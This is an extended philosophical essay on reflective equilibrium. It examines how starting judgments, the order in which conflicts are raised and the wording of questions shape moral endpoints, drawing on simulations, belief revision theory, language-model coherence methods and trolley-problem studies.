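Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favor the method, so real people should do no better than their agents. This is too strong in one respect, because their agents can't reopen cases. That restriction helps each agent reach an equilibrium, but it also makes every early accident permanent, and people who could go back might undo some of them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that rules that guarantee an equilibrium for each agent can make a shared one harder to reach. Their agents also have no preference for simple theories, and Freivogel thinks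 that preference draws people together. The two models are too different to compare their percentages, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against ranking them. In both, the starting point still has a large influence on the endpoint.

### Pluralism about endpoints

Some defenders of reflective equilibrium are not troubled by this. Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer accept that more than one equilibrium can be justified, and Freivogel agrees. He proposes always reporting an equilibrium together with the starting judgments, arguments and weights behind it. On this view, given where each began, Ben is justified in thinking that the bystander must not divert the trolley, and Dev in thinking the opposite. Most combinations of judgments are not an equilibrium for anybody, so it doesn't follow that any view is as good as any other.

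This reply works for whole outlooks, because thousands of possible positions shrink to a few dozen and a person can't combine whichever judgments they like. It helps less with a single question. Ben and Dev want to know whether the bystander may divert the trolley. In the simulations, both answers to every such question appear among the remaining positions, so Brandt's practical complaint still stands.

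Freivogel replies that reflection doesn't have to stop there. If Ben learns that Dev has reflected just as carefully and reached the opposite conclusion, he has a reason to look again at his own view. This seems right, but Freivogel's simulated people never meet, so we don't know whether such encounters would bring their views closer together or drive them further apart. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would agree sooner, but they haven't tested this either. The critics have never said how much agreement would be enough.

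### One person with several starts

Idealized values may differ from person to person, but starting-point dependence is more awkward when it arises within one person. An AI guide has no direct access to someone's starting judgments. It has only what they said in a particular session, and people give different answers on different days, so the same person could reach different endpoints depending on the day.

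Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the case. For controversial cases the figure was 86 to 88 percent, where 50 percent would be no better than chance. Participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time, so the variation was not due to misclicks. A guide that reads Ben's judgments back to him for approval would probably miss this variation too, because he would sincerely confirm one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday.

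A larger study found much the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated cases about 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the case was hard. This instability isn't limited to cases about kidneys. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same trolley-style dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20 percent of the participants in that study switched between saying that someone should sacrifice a few people to save others and saying that they should not. In a blog post about the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), the researchers report that answers to other moral questionnaires were about as unstable, which suggests that people didn't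 switch only because trolley-style dilemmas are designed to be hard.

People's moral judgments can depend on how they are asked as well as on the day they are asked. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two acts was morally better could reverse when they were asked in different ways that should be equivalent.

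Even a small chance of answering differently adds up over a conversation. Suppose Ben states ten contested judgments, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of differing from his usual answer. The chance that all ten match his usual answers is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Across two conversations, a given judgment matches if he gives his usual answer both times (0.81) or departs from it both times (0.01), so the chance that all ten match is 0.82^10, or about 14 percent. The guide will therefore usually start from different judgments each time, even if Ben has not changed his mind.

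Some of these differences will not affect the endpoint. With the weights (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), Ben finishes in the same place whether he mentions his view about the bystander or leaves it out and so starts where Carla does. With (0.55, 0.20, 0.25), he keeps Bystander if the guide records it, but if he hesitates and the guide records nothing, he adopts Let Die and ends up believing that the bystander must not divert the trolley. The omission reverses his final view, and he sees no conflict that would alert him, because the judgment that would have caused one is missing from the record.

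Rawls would leave out judgments that a person makes with hesitation. This has some support, since Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable when people took longer over a case or found it harder. But for Ben, leaving out the shaky judgment settles the question against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's more permissive view that intuitions are "simply opinions" and any of them may serve as a starting point. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, also oppose strict filtering. They think critics pay too much attention to the starting conditions, and that people assess distorted judgments better during reflection than before it. Keeping the shaky judgment seems the better policy for Ben, provided that the guide records how unsure he was, because if it records a guess as a firm judgment, it will later treat it as one.

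Not every change is an error, either. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation (2024)* points to evidence that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences as they choose. Some of the participants Keswani and colleagues followed came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better starting point, or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. The choices alone fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

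## Why it matters which inconsistency is raised first

Even if a guide correctly recorded all of a person's judgments and how sure she was of each, her endpoint could still depend on which conflict the guide raised first. She resolves conflicts one at a time, and each resolution changes the judgments she relies on to resolve the next.

### The suit and the distant child

Elif holds four judgments. The numbers show her confidence in each, where 1 is certainty.

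- Rescue (0.90): it is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save your suit.
- Suit (0.60): it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to charity.
- Distance (0.55): how far away people are makes no moral difference to what we owe them.
- Local (0.50): one may favor the local poor over the distant poor.

If the price of a suit, given to the right charity, would save a distant child's life, then Rescue, Suit and Distance cannot all be true. We can call this the suit conflict. In that case, if a drowning child matters more than a suit, and a distant child matters as much as a near one, Elif should donate the money. Peter Singer made an argument of this kind famous in 1972. Distance and Local also contradict each other, which we can call the local conflict.

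When the guide raises a conflict, Elif gives up whichever judgment in it she is least sure of, much as Goodman advised. Thinking it through makes her a little surer of the other judgments in the conflict, so her confidence in each rises by 0.10.

If the guide raises the suit conflict first, she gives up Distance, the judgment she is least confident in of the three. Rescue rises to 1.00 and Suit to 0.70. This also removes the local conflict, since Distance was one of the two judgments in it. She finishes with Rescue, Suit and Local.

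If the guide raises the local conflict first, she gives up Local, and Distance rises to 0.65. When the suit conflict comes up, Suit is the weakest of the three at 0.60, so she gives it up and finishes with Rescue and Distance.

In the first conversation, Elif concludes that she can buy the suit and give what she likes to the local food bank. In the second, she concludes that she ought to send the money abroad. She applies the same rule to the same judgments both times and, unlike Ana in the formal model, never has to break a tie.

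### Where the difference comes from

Distance is the only judgment that appears in both conflicts. Elif is confident enough in Distance to keep it over Local, but not to keep it over Suit unless she has already kept it over Local. With these numbers, order matters only if her confidence in Distance is between 0.50 and 0.60. Whichever conflict comes first, she gives up Distance below that range and keeps it above.

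The rule also strengthens surviving judgments and never restores a judgment she has given up, even if the reason for giving it up disappears. The table shows what happens when we change each of these features.

| Rule | Suit conflict first | Local conflict first |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors gain 0.10, nothing returns | Rescue, Suit, Local | Rescue, Distance |
| Survivors gain 0.10, judgments return when consistent | Rescue, Suit, Local | Rescue, Distance |
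| Survivors gain nothing, nothing returns | Rescue, Suit, Local | Rescue, Suit |
| Survivors gain nothing, judgments return when consistent | Rescue, Suit, Local | Rescue, Suit, Local |

The third row is the oddest result. Elif gives up Local because it contradicts Distance, then gives up Distance because of the suit, so she has lost Local for the sake of a judgment she no longer holds. Letting her take Local back fixes this, but only if Distance has not grown stronger in the meantime. In the second row, she can't take Local back because she still holds Distance, which contradicts it.

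The gain of 0.10 is invented, and how much surer people become is an empirical question. In this example, any gain above 0.05 is enough to raise Distance above Suit. It is also unclear whether Elif is entitled to the gain. If she kept Distance merely because she was already surer of it than of Local, she has learned nothing new in its favor. But if the comparison made her think of a good reason for Distance, some gain would be appropriate, and the problem is that she never got far enough in the other conversation to think of that reason.

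Freezing Elif's confidence and letting dropped judgments return solves her problem, but not every case. Suppose a person holds four judgments, W, X, Y and Z, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each contradicts only its neighbors in the list. If the guide starts with W and X, she drops X, then drops Z when Y and Z come up, and ends with W and Y. If it starts with X and Y, she drops Y, which removes the conflict between Y and Z. She then drops X because it contradicts W, and ends with W and Z. Y can't return because it contradicts Z. She is surer of Y than of Z, but nothing prompts her to compare them because the judgments she still holds don't conflict.

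### Repairing everything at once

Elif could instead look at all the conflicts together. She has three ways to restore consistency without giving up more than she needs to. Freivogel points out that consistency alone doesn't determine which to choose, so Elif needs a further rule. One candidate is to give up as little total confidence as possible, measured by her initial confidence levels.

| What she keeps | What she gives up | Total confidence given up |
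|---|---|---|
| Rescue, Suit, Local | Distance | 0.55 |
| Rescue, Distance | Suit, Local | 1.10 |
| Suit, Distance | Rescue, Local | 1.40 |

The first option is much better under this rule, whichever conflict the guide mentions first, because the rule compares whole sets of judgments and ignores how Elif reached them. By this measure, the conversation that began with the local conflict changed her judgments twice as much as necessary.

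The rule's result doesn't depend on the order of the conflicts, but it does depend on how the guide divides Elif's views into sentences, so it doesn't establish that Rescue, Suit and Local are what she really thinks. If the guide had recorded Distance twice in different words, as "miles don't matter" and "near and far strangers have equal claims", each at 0.55, giving up both would mean losing a total of 1.10. Giving up Suit and Local would lose exactly the same amount, so the rule would produce a tie instead of a clear winner.

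Other rules also ignore order. For example, Elif could go through her judgments from the most confident to the least, keeping each one that fits with those she has already kept. With her actual numbers, this also leaves her with Rescue, Suit and Local. In the W, X, Y and Z case, it always gives W and Y. But if her confidence in Distance were 0.65, the two rules would give different results. Going from the top, she would keep Rescue and Distance and then have to reject Suit and Local. Minimizing the total loss, she would still give up Distance, losing 0.65 rather than 1.10. Going from the top allows one strong judgment to override several weaker ones, while minimizing the total loss adds the weaker ones together. Someone who removes the influence of order therefore still has to choose a rule, and reasonable people could choose either.

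### Path dependence as an objection to reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have raised the possibility of such cases as an objection to reflective equilibrium itself. Freivogel credits the objection to Tristram McPherson and to Daniel Bonevac, who argued in 2004 from the theory of belief revision. They hold that the process can reach different endpoints because of the order of the steps, or because more than one adjustment is permissible at some step.

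McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015), focuses on wide reflection, in which a person could consider the arguments in a vast number of different orders, and expects that these orders would not all lead to one ethical theory, or even to a cluster of similar ones. If so, there may be no fact about what a person would believe in wide reflective equilibrium, only facts about what they would believe if they reached it by a particular route.

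Ten conflicts can come up in 3,628,800 orders, but many of these will lead to the same endpoint. Most pairs of conflicts may have no judgment in common, and when a pair does share one, that judgment may be so strong or so weak that it is kept or given up whatever the order. Elif can make her four judgments consistent in three ways without giving up more than she needs to, but she never reaches the one without Rescue, because she is always surer of Rescue than of the judgments it conflicts with. The premise that order can make a substantial difference is much easier to accept than the prediction that the endpoints won't even be similar. The suit example supports the premise, since Elif's two endpoints have opposite implications for what she should do with her money, but it can't show how common such cases are.

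McPherson says in a footnote, citing Bonevac, that updating procedures without path dependence typically have other objectionable features. This is a reply to the objection that an ideal reasoner would use a procedure in which order has no effect. For example, Elif could give up every judgment that conflicts with another. The order would then be irrelevant, but she would have no views left, not even about the drowning child. The two joint rules above do much better than this, so the footnote doesn't prove that every such procedure is bad. But they also have faults, since both treat her initial confidences as final, although wide reflection is supposed to be able to change them.

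### Order in the theory of belief revision

Belief revision theory studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it accepts something new. It is clearly related to reflective equilibrium. Peter Gärdenfors, one of its founders, described a rational state of belief as one "in equilibrium under all forces of internal criticism" (quoted in *Belief Revision*). The theory's best-known rules, the AGM postulates, are named after Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who proposed them in 1985.

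Chandler and Booth (2025) set out these postulates in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*. One requires the agent to accept the new sentence, and another requires the resulting beliefs to be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. Together they make order matter, because an agent who accepts a sentence and then its negation ends up believing the negation, while the reverse order leaves the agent believing the original sentence. *Order effects in dynamic semantics* (2013) draws a similar contrast between adding propositions, where order is irrelevant, and revising beliefs, where order effects are everywhere.

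This can happen even when two sentences don't contradict each other. Suit and Distance are compatible on their own, but someone who is certain of Rescue can't hold both. If she starts with no view on either and accepts one and then the other, she has to give up the one she accepted first.

In Elif's conversation, the opposite happened. She kept her judgment about distance because it had prevailed in an earlier conflict, which made her more confident in it when a harder one came up. In a real conversation, a person could both gain confidence in judgments that prevail early and favor later ones because they are new, so we can't tell from the order alone which judgments they will keep.

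According to *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), most schemes for repeated revision depend on the history of changes, and the usual rationale is that the "most recent is best". This makes much less sense for moral arguments than for weather reports, where the newer report may reflect a change in the weather. If a guide happens to raise the drowning child example last, that is no evidence that it deserves more weight.

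History can also matter when two people currently believe the same things. Lexicographic revision, which Chandler and Booth list among the standard methods, ranks every possibility in which the new sentence is true above every possibility in which it is false. Suppose two people revise their beliefs this way. One accepts principle A and then principle B, the other accepts B and then A, and neither sees a conflict. They now agree. If both later learn that A and B cannot both be true, the first keeps B and the second keeps A. A researcher who compared their beliefs before that discovery would have found no path dependence.

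Another result concerns judgments that arrive together. Chandler and Booth discuss an electrical circuit with an adder and a multiplier. Someone with no information about either comes to believe that both work, then learns that the multiplier is broken. She should still believe that the adder works. But Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's widely used rules for repeated revision include the principle that a later sentence cancels an earlier one it contradicts. If she took in "the adder and the multiplier both work" as one sentence, learning that the multiplier is broken cancels all of it, and she loses her belief about the adder. James Delgrande and Yi Jin reply that she should have taken in two sentences together, one for each component, so that she would lose only the one about the multiplier.

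A guide also has to choose whether to record what someone says as one judgment or several. Suppose Elif agrees that "neither distance nor nationality matters" and later changes her mind about nationality. If the guide has stored her answer as a single judgment, it may also discard her view that distance doesn't matter.

Chandler and Booth use the term "parallel revision" for accepting several sentences at once. Order doesn't matter within such a step, but parallel revision still wouldn't settle Elif's conflicts. It requires her to accept every sentence, so if the sentences contradict each other, her beliefs will too. To avoid this, she would first have to decide which judgments to leave out, which was her original problem.

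### When order cannot matter

Under the AGM postulates, the order in which a person accepts two new sentences makes no difference to what she ends up believing if accepting either one first would not lead her to reject the other. Both orders then leave her with the beliefs she would have had by accepting the two together. Order also makes no difference when she repairs conflicts within her existing views if no view belongs to more than one conflict, because repairing one conflict then leaves the others exactly as they were. A guide could check for such overlap fairly easily, but only among the conflicts it has already found.

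The order also makes no difference if we treat confidence as probability and update it by the usual rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that Elif's four confidences are independent probabilities. When she learns that Distance and Local cannot both be true, she rules out every combination that contains both and rescales the rest. Distance falls from 0.55 to 0.38, and Local from 0.50 to 0.31. When she then learns about the suit conflict, Distance falls further, to 0.22. If she learns about the suit conflict first, Distance falls to 0.36 and then to the same 0.22. Either way, she finishes with Rescue at 0.87, Suit at 0.50 and Local at 0.39.

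On this approach, finding a conflict makes Distance less credible, whereas the original rule made it more credible for beating Local. Learning that a judgment is incompatible with something else she finds plausible gives her a reason to doubt it, even if she still prefers it to the alternative. So anyone who treats confidence as probability should be suspicious of the extra 0.10.

Elif still has to decide what to accept. Dellsén proposes in *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* that a person in reflective equilibrium accepts exactly what follows from the most probable maximally comprehensive theory. For Elif, we can treat such a theory as one that accepts or rejects each of the four judgments. Two theories tie as the most probable, at 21 percent each. Both accept Rescue and Suit and reject Distance, and they differ only about Local. If she had been slightly surer of Local at the start,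 the theory that accepts Rescue, Suit and Local would have been the most probable. The theory that accepts only Rescue and Distance, her other endpoint, has a probability of 17 percent. So there is an order-independent answer, apart from the tie over Local, but it is not much more probable than the one she would reach by talking about the local poor first.

### Language models and resampled answers

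An AI guide built on a language model might be able to judge how well a whole set of views fits together. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of how language models can become more accurate without outside feedback, by searching for answers that make one another predictable. They relate this search to reflective equilibrium. They measure coherence as the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together, which they build up one answer at a time.

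For this to work, the order of the answers must not affect the total. Qiu and colleagues therefore require what they call the chain rule:

P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Here x and y are answers to two different questions. This rule always holds for ordinary probabilities, because both sides equal the probability of x and y together. It holds only approximately for a language model, whose predictions can change when the same earlier answers appear in a different order. Qiu and colleagues say that it is unclear how well the rule holds in practice and that nobody has established a formal limit on the error. They are not very worried, partly because the examples in their sequences are well mixed. A conversation with ten turns about a drowning child before any about local charities is not well mixed, so there is less reason to be confident that a guide would assess Elif's judgments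 the same way in either order.

They also give an example, about sauces, of how choosing one answer at a time can go wrong. In a simplified version, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent divide evenly among four combinations of other sauces, with 17.5 percent choosing each. Mayonnaise on both is the most common combination. But someone who picks the most popular burger sauce first will choose mustard or the other alternative, since each has 35 percent and mayonnaise has only 30, and must then pick a fries sauce to match. Starting with the fries also misses the best combination, so a guide can't assume that an endpoint is the most coherent one just because it stays the same when the order changes.

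Qiu and colleagues use a search method called Gibbs sampling, which picks a question at random, draws a new answer to it based on the current answers to all the others, and repeats. Each step is as local as one of Elif's repairs, but a rejected judgment can always return. They show that under mild conditions, the starting answers stop mattering in the long run.

The process settles into a probability distribution over sets of answers. If we applied it to Elif's four judgments and made the contradictory combinations extremely unlikely, it would spend about 21 percent of its time with Rescue, Suit and Local accepted, another 21 percent with only Rescue and Suit accepted, 17 percent with only Rescue and Distance accepted, and the rest in less probable combinations. Two long runs would give about the same percentages, but if we stopped each at a random moment, they could easily be in different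 positions.

Qiu and colleagues include a setting, β, and raising it makes the process favor the most coherent positions more strongly. In the limit, the process visits only the best positions, and Elif would still have two of these because of the tie over Local. A high β also makes a good position harder to leave. To get from Rescue and Suit to Rescue and Distance by single changes, the process has to drop Suit before it can add Distance. The position in between is two thirds as probable as the one it is leaving when β is 1, but only about 1/58 as probable when β is 10, so the process could stay near its first endpoint for a very long time. Qiu and colleagues warn about this, and note that their guarantee doesn't cover how long the process will take.

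They had a related problem when they tried the method on school mathematics questions with a small language model. When each new answer depended only on the current set of answers, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of responses, and results varied much more from run to run. Drawing half of the new answers from the model as it was before the process began helped. In the best setting, accuracy rose from about 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds. Elif could similarly keep going back to how sure she was of Distance before she had chosen it over anything else.

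## How question order and wording change people's moral judgments

In the example of the suit and the distant child, Elif's confidence in a judgment changed only when the guide raised a conflict involving it. Real people's judgments shift more easily. Their judgment of a case can depend on which case they judged just before it, or on the wording of the question, even if nobody has pointed out an inconsistency. Psychologists have measured both effects many times, mostly in sessions lasting a few minutes.

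### One case after another

Most experiments on order use two trolley cases, Switch and Push (also called Footbridge). People usually accept a bystander diverting the trolley in Switch, but are much less willing to accept pushing a man off a bridge in Push.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people several series of dilemmas in different orders. Order affected the answers when a series contained a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear".

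Later experiments found that order mainly affects one of the two cases. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello reported in 2008 that 94 percent of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they judged Switch first, but only 78 percent did after judging Footbridge. Acceptance of Footbridge was almost the same in either order, at 46 and 48 percent. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects these and many other figures from published studies.

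Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that this pattern is general, and that order changes only judgments of acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when the case just before involved an act they found unacceptable. They had people judge five trolley cases, starting with either the most or the least agreeable. In Switch, 32 percent said the agent shouldn't divert the trolley when the series began with the most agreeable case, and 68 percent when it began with the least agreeable. For Push, the figures were 76 and 80 percent. Only 25 people saw each order, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

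### Philosophers and their principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in moral philosophers, academics from other fields, and people outside universities, even though the philosophers had known these cases for years. Besides trolley cases, the study used pairs that contrast doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a drowning person's life preserver and failing to offer him your own. It also used pairs about moral luck, such as two people who drive drunk, only one of whom kills somebody.

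After participants had all seen the same cases in different orders, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley. Among philosophers who had seen the side-effect case first, 62 percent endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen the cases in the other order. Endorsement was 70 percent among philosophers who had seen both the trolley and moral luck cases in the order that encourages people to draw distinctions, and 28 percent among those who had seen both in the opposite order.

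The results for other principles were less consistent. Order also affected philosophers' views on moral luck, but not on acts and omissions. For the other groups it was the reverse. Perhaps many non-philosophers didn't connect the doctrine of double effect with cases they had judged several pages earlier. If so, the order effect carried over to the principle among philosophers because they were skilled at matching principles to cases. An AI guide has this skill too, and could carry the effect over for people who would not have made the connection themselves.

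This step from cases to principles affects the endpoint more than a changed judgment about any single case. If question order only made Ana harsher about one carer, her other judgments might later correct the mistake. But if the order leads her to adopt a principle, she will apply it to cases nobody has mentioned yet. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first may later use it to decide whether a doctor may give a dying patient painkillers that will shorten her life. The new judgment will fit the principle and seem to support it, and nothing in their views will show that the order of two trolley cases influenced them.

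### What reflection and expertise changed

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the effect in a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case. Half judged Push, and the rest judged Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the path of a runaway boxcar. Participants rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the table, d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

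| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average rating for Switch was on the good side of the midpoint when it came first and on the bad side when it came second. People rated Drop and Push slightly better when they came second, so the effect was larger for Switch but not confined to it. Order also affected whether people treated the cases alike. Among those who saw Push and Switch, 24 percent gave both the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Push came first.

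Half of the participants were told to reflect by thinking of arguments for and against their first reaction, and by considering how they would respond to variants of the case or to other descriptions of it. They then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection did change their answers, since 39 percent of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order, even though the study was large enough to detect a small reduction.

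Expertise didn't reduce the order effects either. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they already had a stable opinion about it were just as affected as the rest. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated both cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second. That change was bigger than among other philosophers, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found these results surprising, and they still suspect that some level of expertise would protect people from order effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later work has confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgments about cases.

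The effect on principles did not reappear in the second study. 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the first study. The confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the first study's 16 points. But the second study left out the moral luck cases, put other questions between the trolley cases and the principles, and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were both tested in conditions close to the original and unfamiliar with earlier research of this kind, which is too few to settle the matter. The effect on judgments about cases is well established, but the effect on principles rests mainly on one study that its own authors failed to replicate.

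There was better evidence that the choice of cases affects principles. Push and Drop both involve using a person's death as a means, so they are alike under the doctrine of double effect. Yet 60 percent of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push, compared with 50 percent after seeing Drop. Presumably the physical contact in Push made it seem worse than Switch, and the doctrine was a convenient explanation, even though it has nothing to do with contact. The difference was smaller among philosophers and could be due to chance. But the choice of case did affect their views on whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them less directly.

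### The same case in other words

The classic framing experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns a deadly disease. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, 800 people are expected to die. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32 percent chose it when they described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent. Being told to reflect didn't reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on framing effects.

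Each participant then saw a second, similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers to it were closer to what people usually say under the first wording. Someone who first saw the wording about deaths still answered the second problem partly as if it were about deaths. A guide that restates a question neutrally can't assume that the original wording no longer affects the answer.

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, which would make it sensible to prefer the certain option under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the second problem should then have shown the same pattern as the first, because it used the same words, and that experts should have known the numbers were exact.

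McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral options in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect between groups was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. An effect of 0.50 would put the average person in one group at about the 69th percentile of the other, and an effect of 0.22 at about the 59th, compared with the 50th if wording made no difference. The correction is rough, since it adds 93 hypothetical results to stand in for unpublished studies, but most of the uncertainty is about whether the effect is moderate or small. The effect isn't limited to the disease problem, since the uncorrected estimate for other scenarios was 0.46.

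Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate how many people would change their answer, which none of these figures measures. She subtracted the percentage of people who make a judgment under one order or wording from the percentage who make it under the other. Across the studies she collected, the difference averaged about 20 percentage points and ranged from 4 to 40. She thinks that a judgment with an 80 percent chance of staying the same under such a change is probably reliable enough to be justified, at least until someone gives a reason against it.

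McDonald and colleagues object that we can't tell from a difference between two groups how likely any one person is to answer differently. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would approve of an act under one wording and 40 would under another. At least 20 people must change their answer, but 80 would if 50 switched from approval to disapproval and 30 switched the other way. Demaree-Cotton's figures are therefore minimums. They also leave out comparisons in which researchers found no significant effect, and including those would lower the average.

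To count the people who change their judgment, researchers have to show each person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect, and argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves show the extent of such effects. But people also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *How stable are moral judgments*, an average of 14 percent of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first two sessions, although the dilemmas came in the same order and only the characters' names differed. Random changes like these tend to cancel out in comparisons between large groups, but they add to the count of people who change their judgment. If 20 percent of a person's answers changed when the wording did, much of that could be ordinary variation between sessions.

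Other wording changes are harder to classify. In one study that Demaree-Cotton discusses, 53 percent of non-philosophers said that "Jim" was morally obligated to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19 percent said so when the question was about "you". Philosophers went the other way, with 9 percent for Jim and 36 percent for "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a mere framing effect, because people know a great deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. *Wording effects in moral judgments* found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so the answers need not conflict. But if Ana says the carer's lie isn't forbidden and the guide records that she thinks it isn't wrong, the guide has made a mistake that she may not notice.

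People's views about which features of a case matter may be more stable than their verdicts. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes a study in which framing did not affect people's views about whether a given feature was morally relevant. But two people who agree that consent and the number of deaths both matter can still reach opposite verdicts if they weigh them differently.

### Beliefs that shift to fit a verdict

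The example of Elif assumed that she became 0.10 surer of each judgment that survived a conflict. There is some evidence that people do something like this, though it comes from a legal case. In experiments published in 1999, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked participants to decide an invented libel suit. Participants gave their opinion on each disputed point separately, then again after reaching a verdict. Their first opinions on the different points had little to do with one another, but their later ones mostly supported their verdict, whichever side it favored. Holyoak and Simon called these changes coherence shifts and found that they began before participants had committed to a decision.

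They also changed one fact about the defendant's motives, which affected both the verdict and opinions on points not directly connected with his motives. Considerations that at first seemed neutral or even contrary to a conclusion can therefore come to support it without anyone offering a new argument. If someone in Elif's position decides the local conflict in favor of Distance, she might think less of Suit before the guide has mentioned it.

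This makes agreement within a person's views weaker evidence than it seems. If Elif finishes with ten judgments that all support her principle, it matters how many of them supported it before she began to favor it. We can't tell from the experiments how large such shifts would be in a moral conversation, and a change in a rating isn't the same as a change in confidence. But even small shifts could matter when two judgments are as close as Elif's were.

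### When an order effect may be learning

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, people judge a case differently because they have already considered another one. In a genuine ordering effect, people who have considered the same cases still disagree because they considered them in different orders. Horne and Livengood argue that there is good evidence for updating effects, but that these are not in themselves a reason to distrust people's judgments, since an earlier case may be relevant to a later one.

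To see how this could work, suppose Femi is 90 percent sure that pushing the man is wrong and 40 percent sure that diverting the trolley is wrong, and treats the two questions as independent. After seeing both cases, he decides that either both actions are wrong or both are permissible. His original probabilities for these outcomes were 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) and 0.06 (0.1 × 0.6), so his confidence that both are wrong becomes 0.36/0.42, or about 86 percent.

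If Femi sees Push first, he answers 90 percent for Push and 86 percent for Switch. If he sees Switch first, he answers 40 percent for Switch, since he hasn't seen Push yet, and then 86 percent for Push. Order changes his answer about Switch a lot but barely changes his answer about Push, and he treats the cases as more alike when Push comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same pattern. But Femi ends with the same view in both orders, and would say so if anyone asked him about Switch again.

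The pattern in the case judgments doesn't show by itself that anyone's final view depends on order. But it is hard to explain the pattern as learning from the first case, because most of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem. Someone who has taught both cases for twenty years learns nothing new from reading Push before Switch, yet familiarity did not reduce the effect. Horne and Livengood mention that rereading a case might make some of its features more vivid. Such a reminder can be useful, but the philosophers who saw Switch first were reminded of the same features a minute later.

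To help separate learning from bias, researchers could ask about both cases again once people have seen both. If people have learned from the comparison, those who began with Switch should revise their answer and agree with the other group. If the groups still differ, what they know about the cases can't explain the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's questions about principles were a test of this kind, because everyone had seen the cases by then, and they showed an order effect in 2012 but not in 2015. Researchers could also insert an earlier case that is as upsetting as Switch but has nothing else in common with it, which shouldn't affect the answers of people who are learning by comparison.

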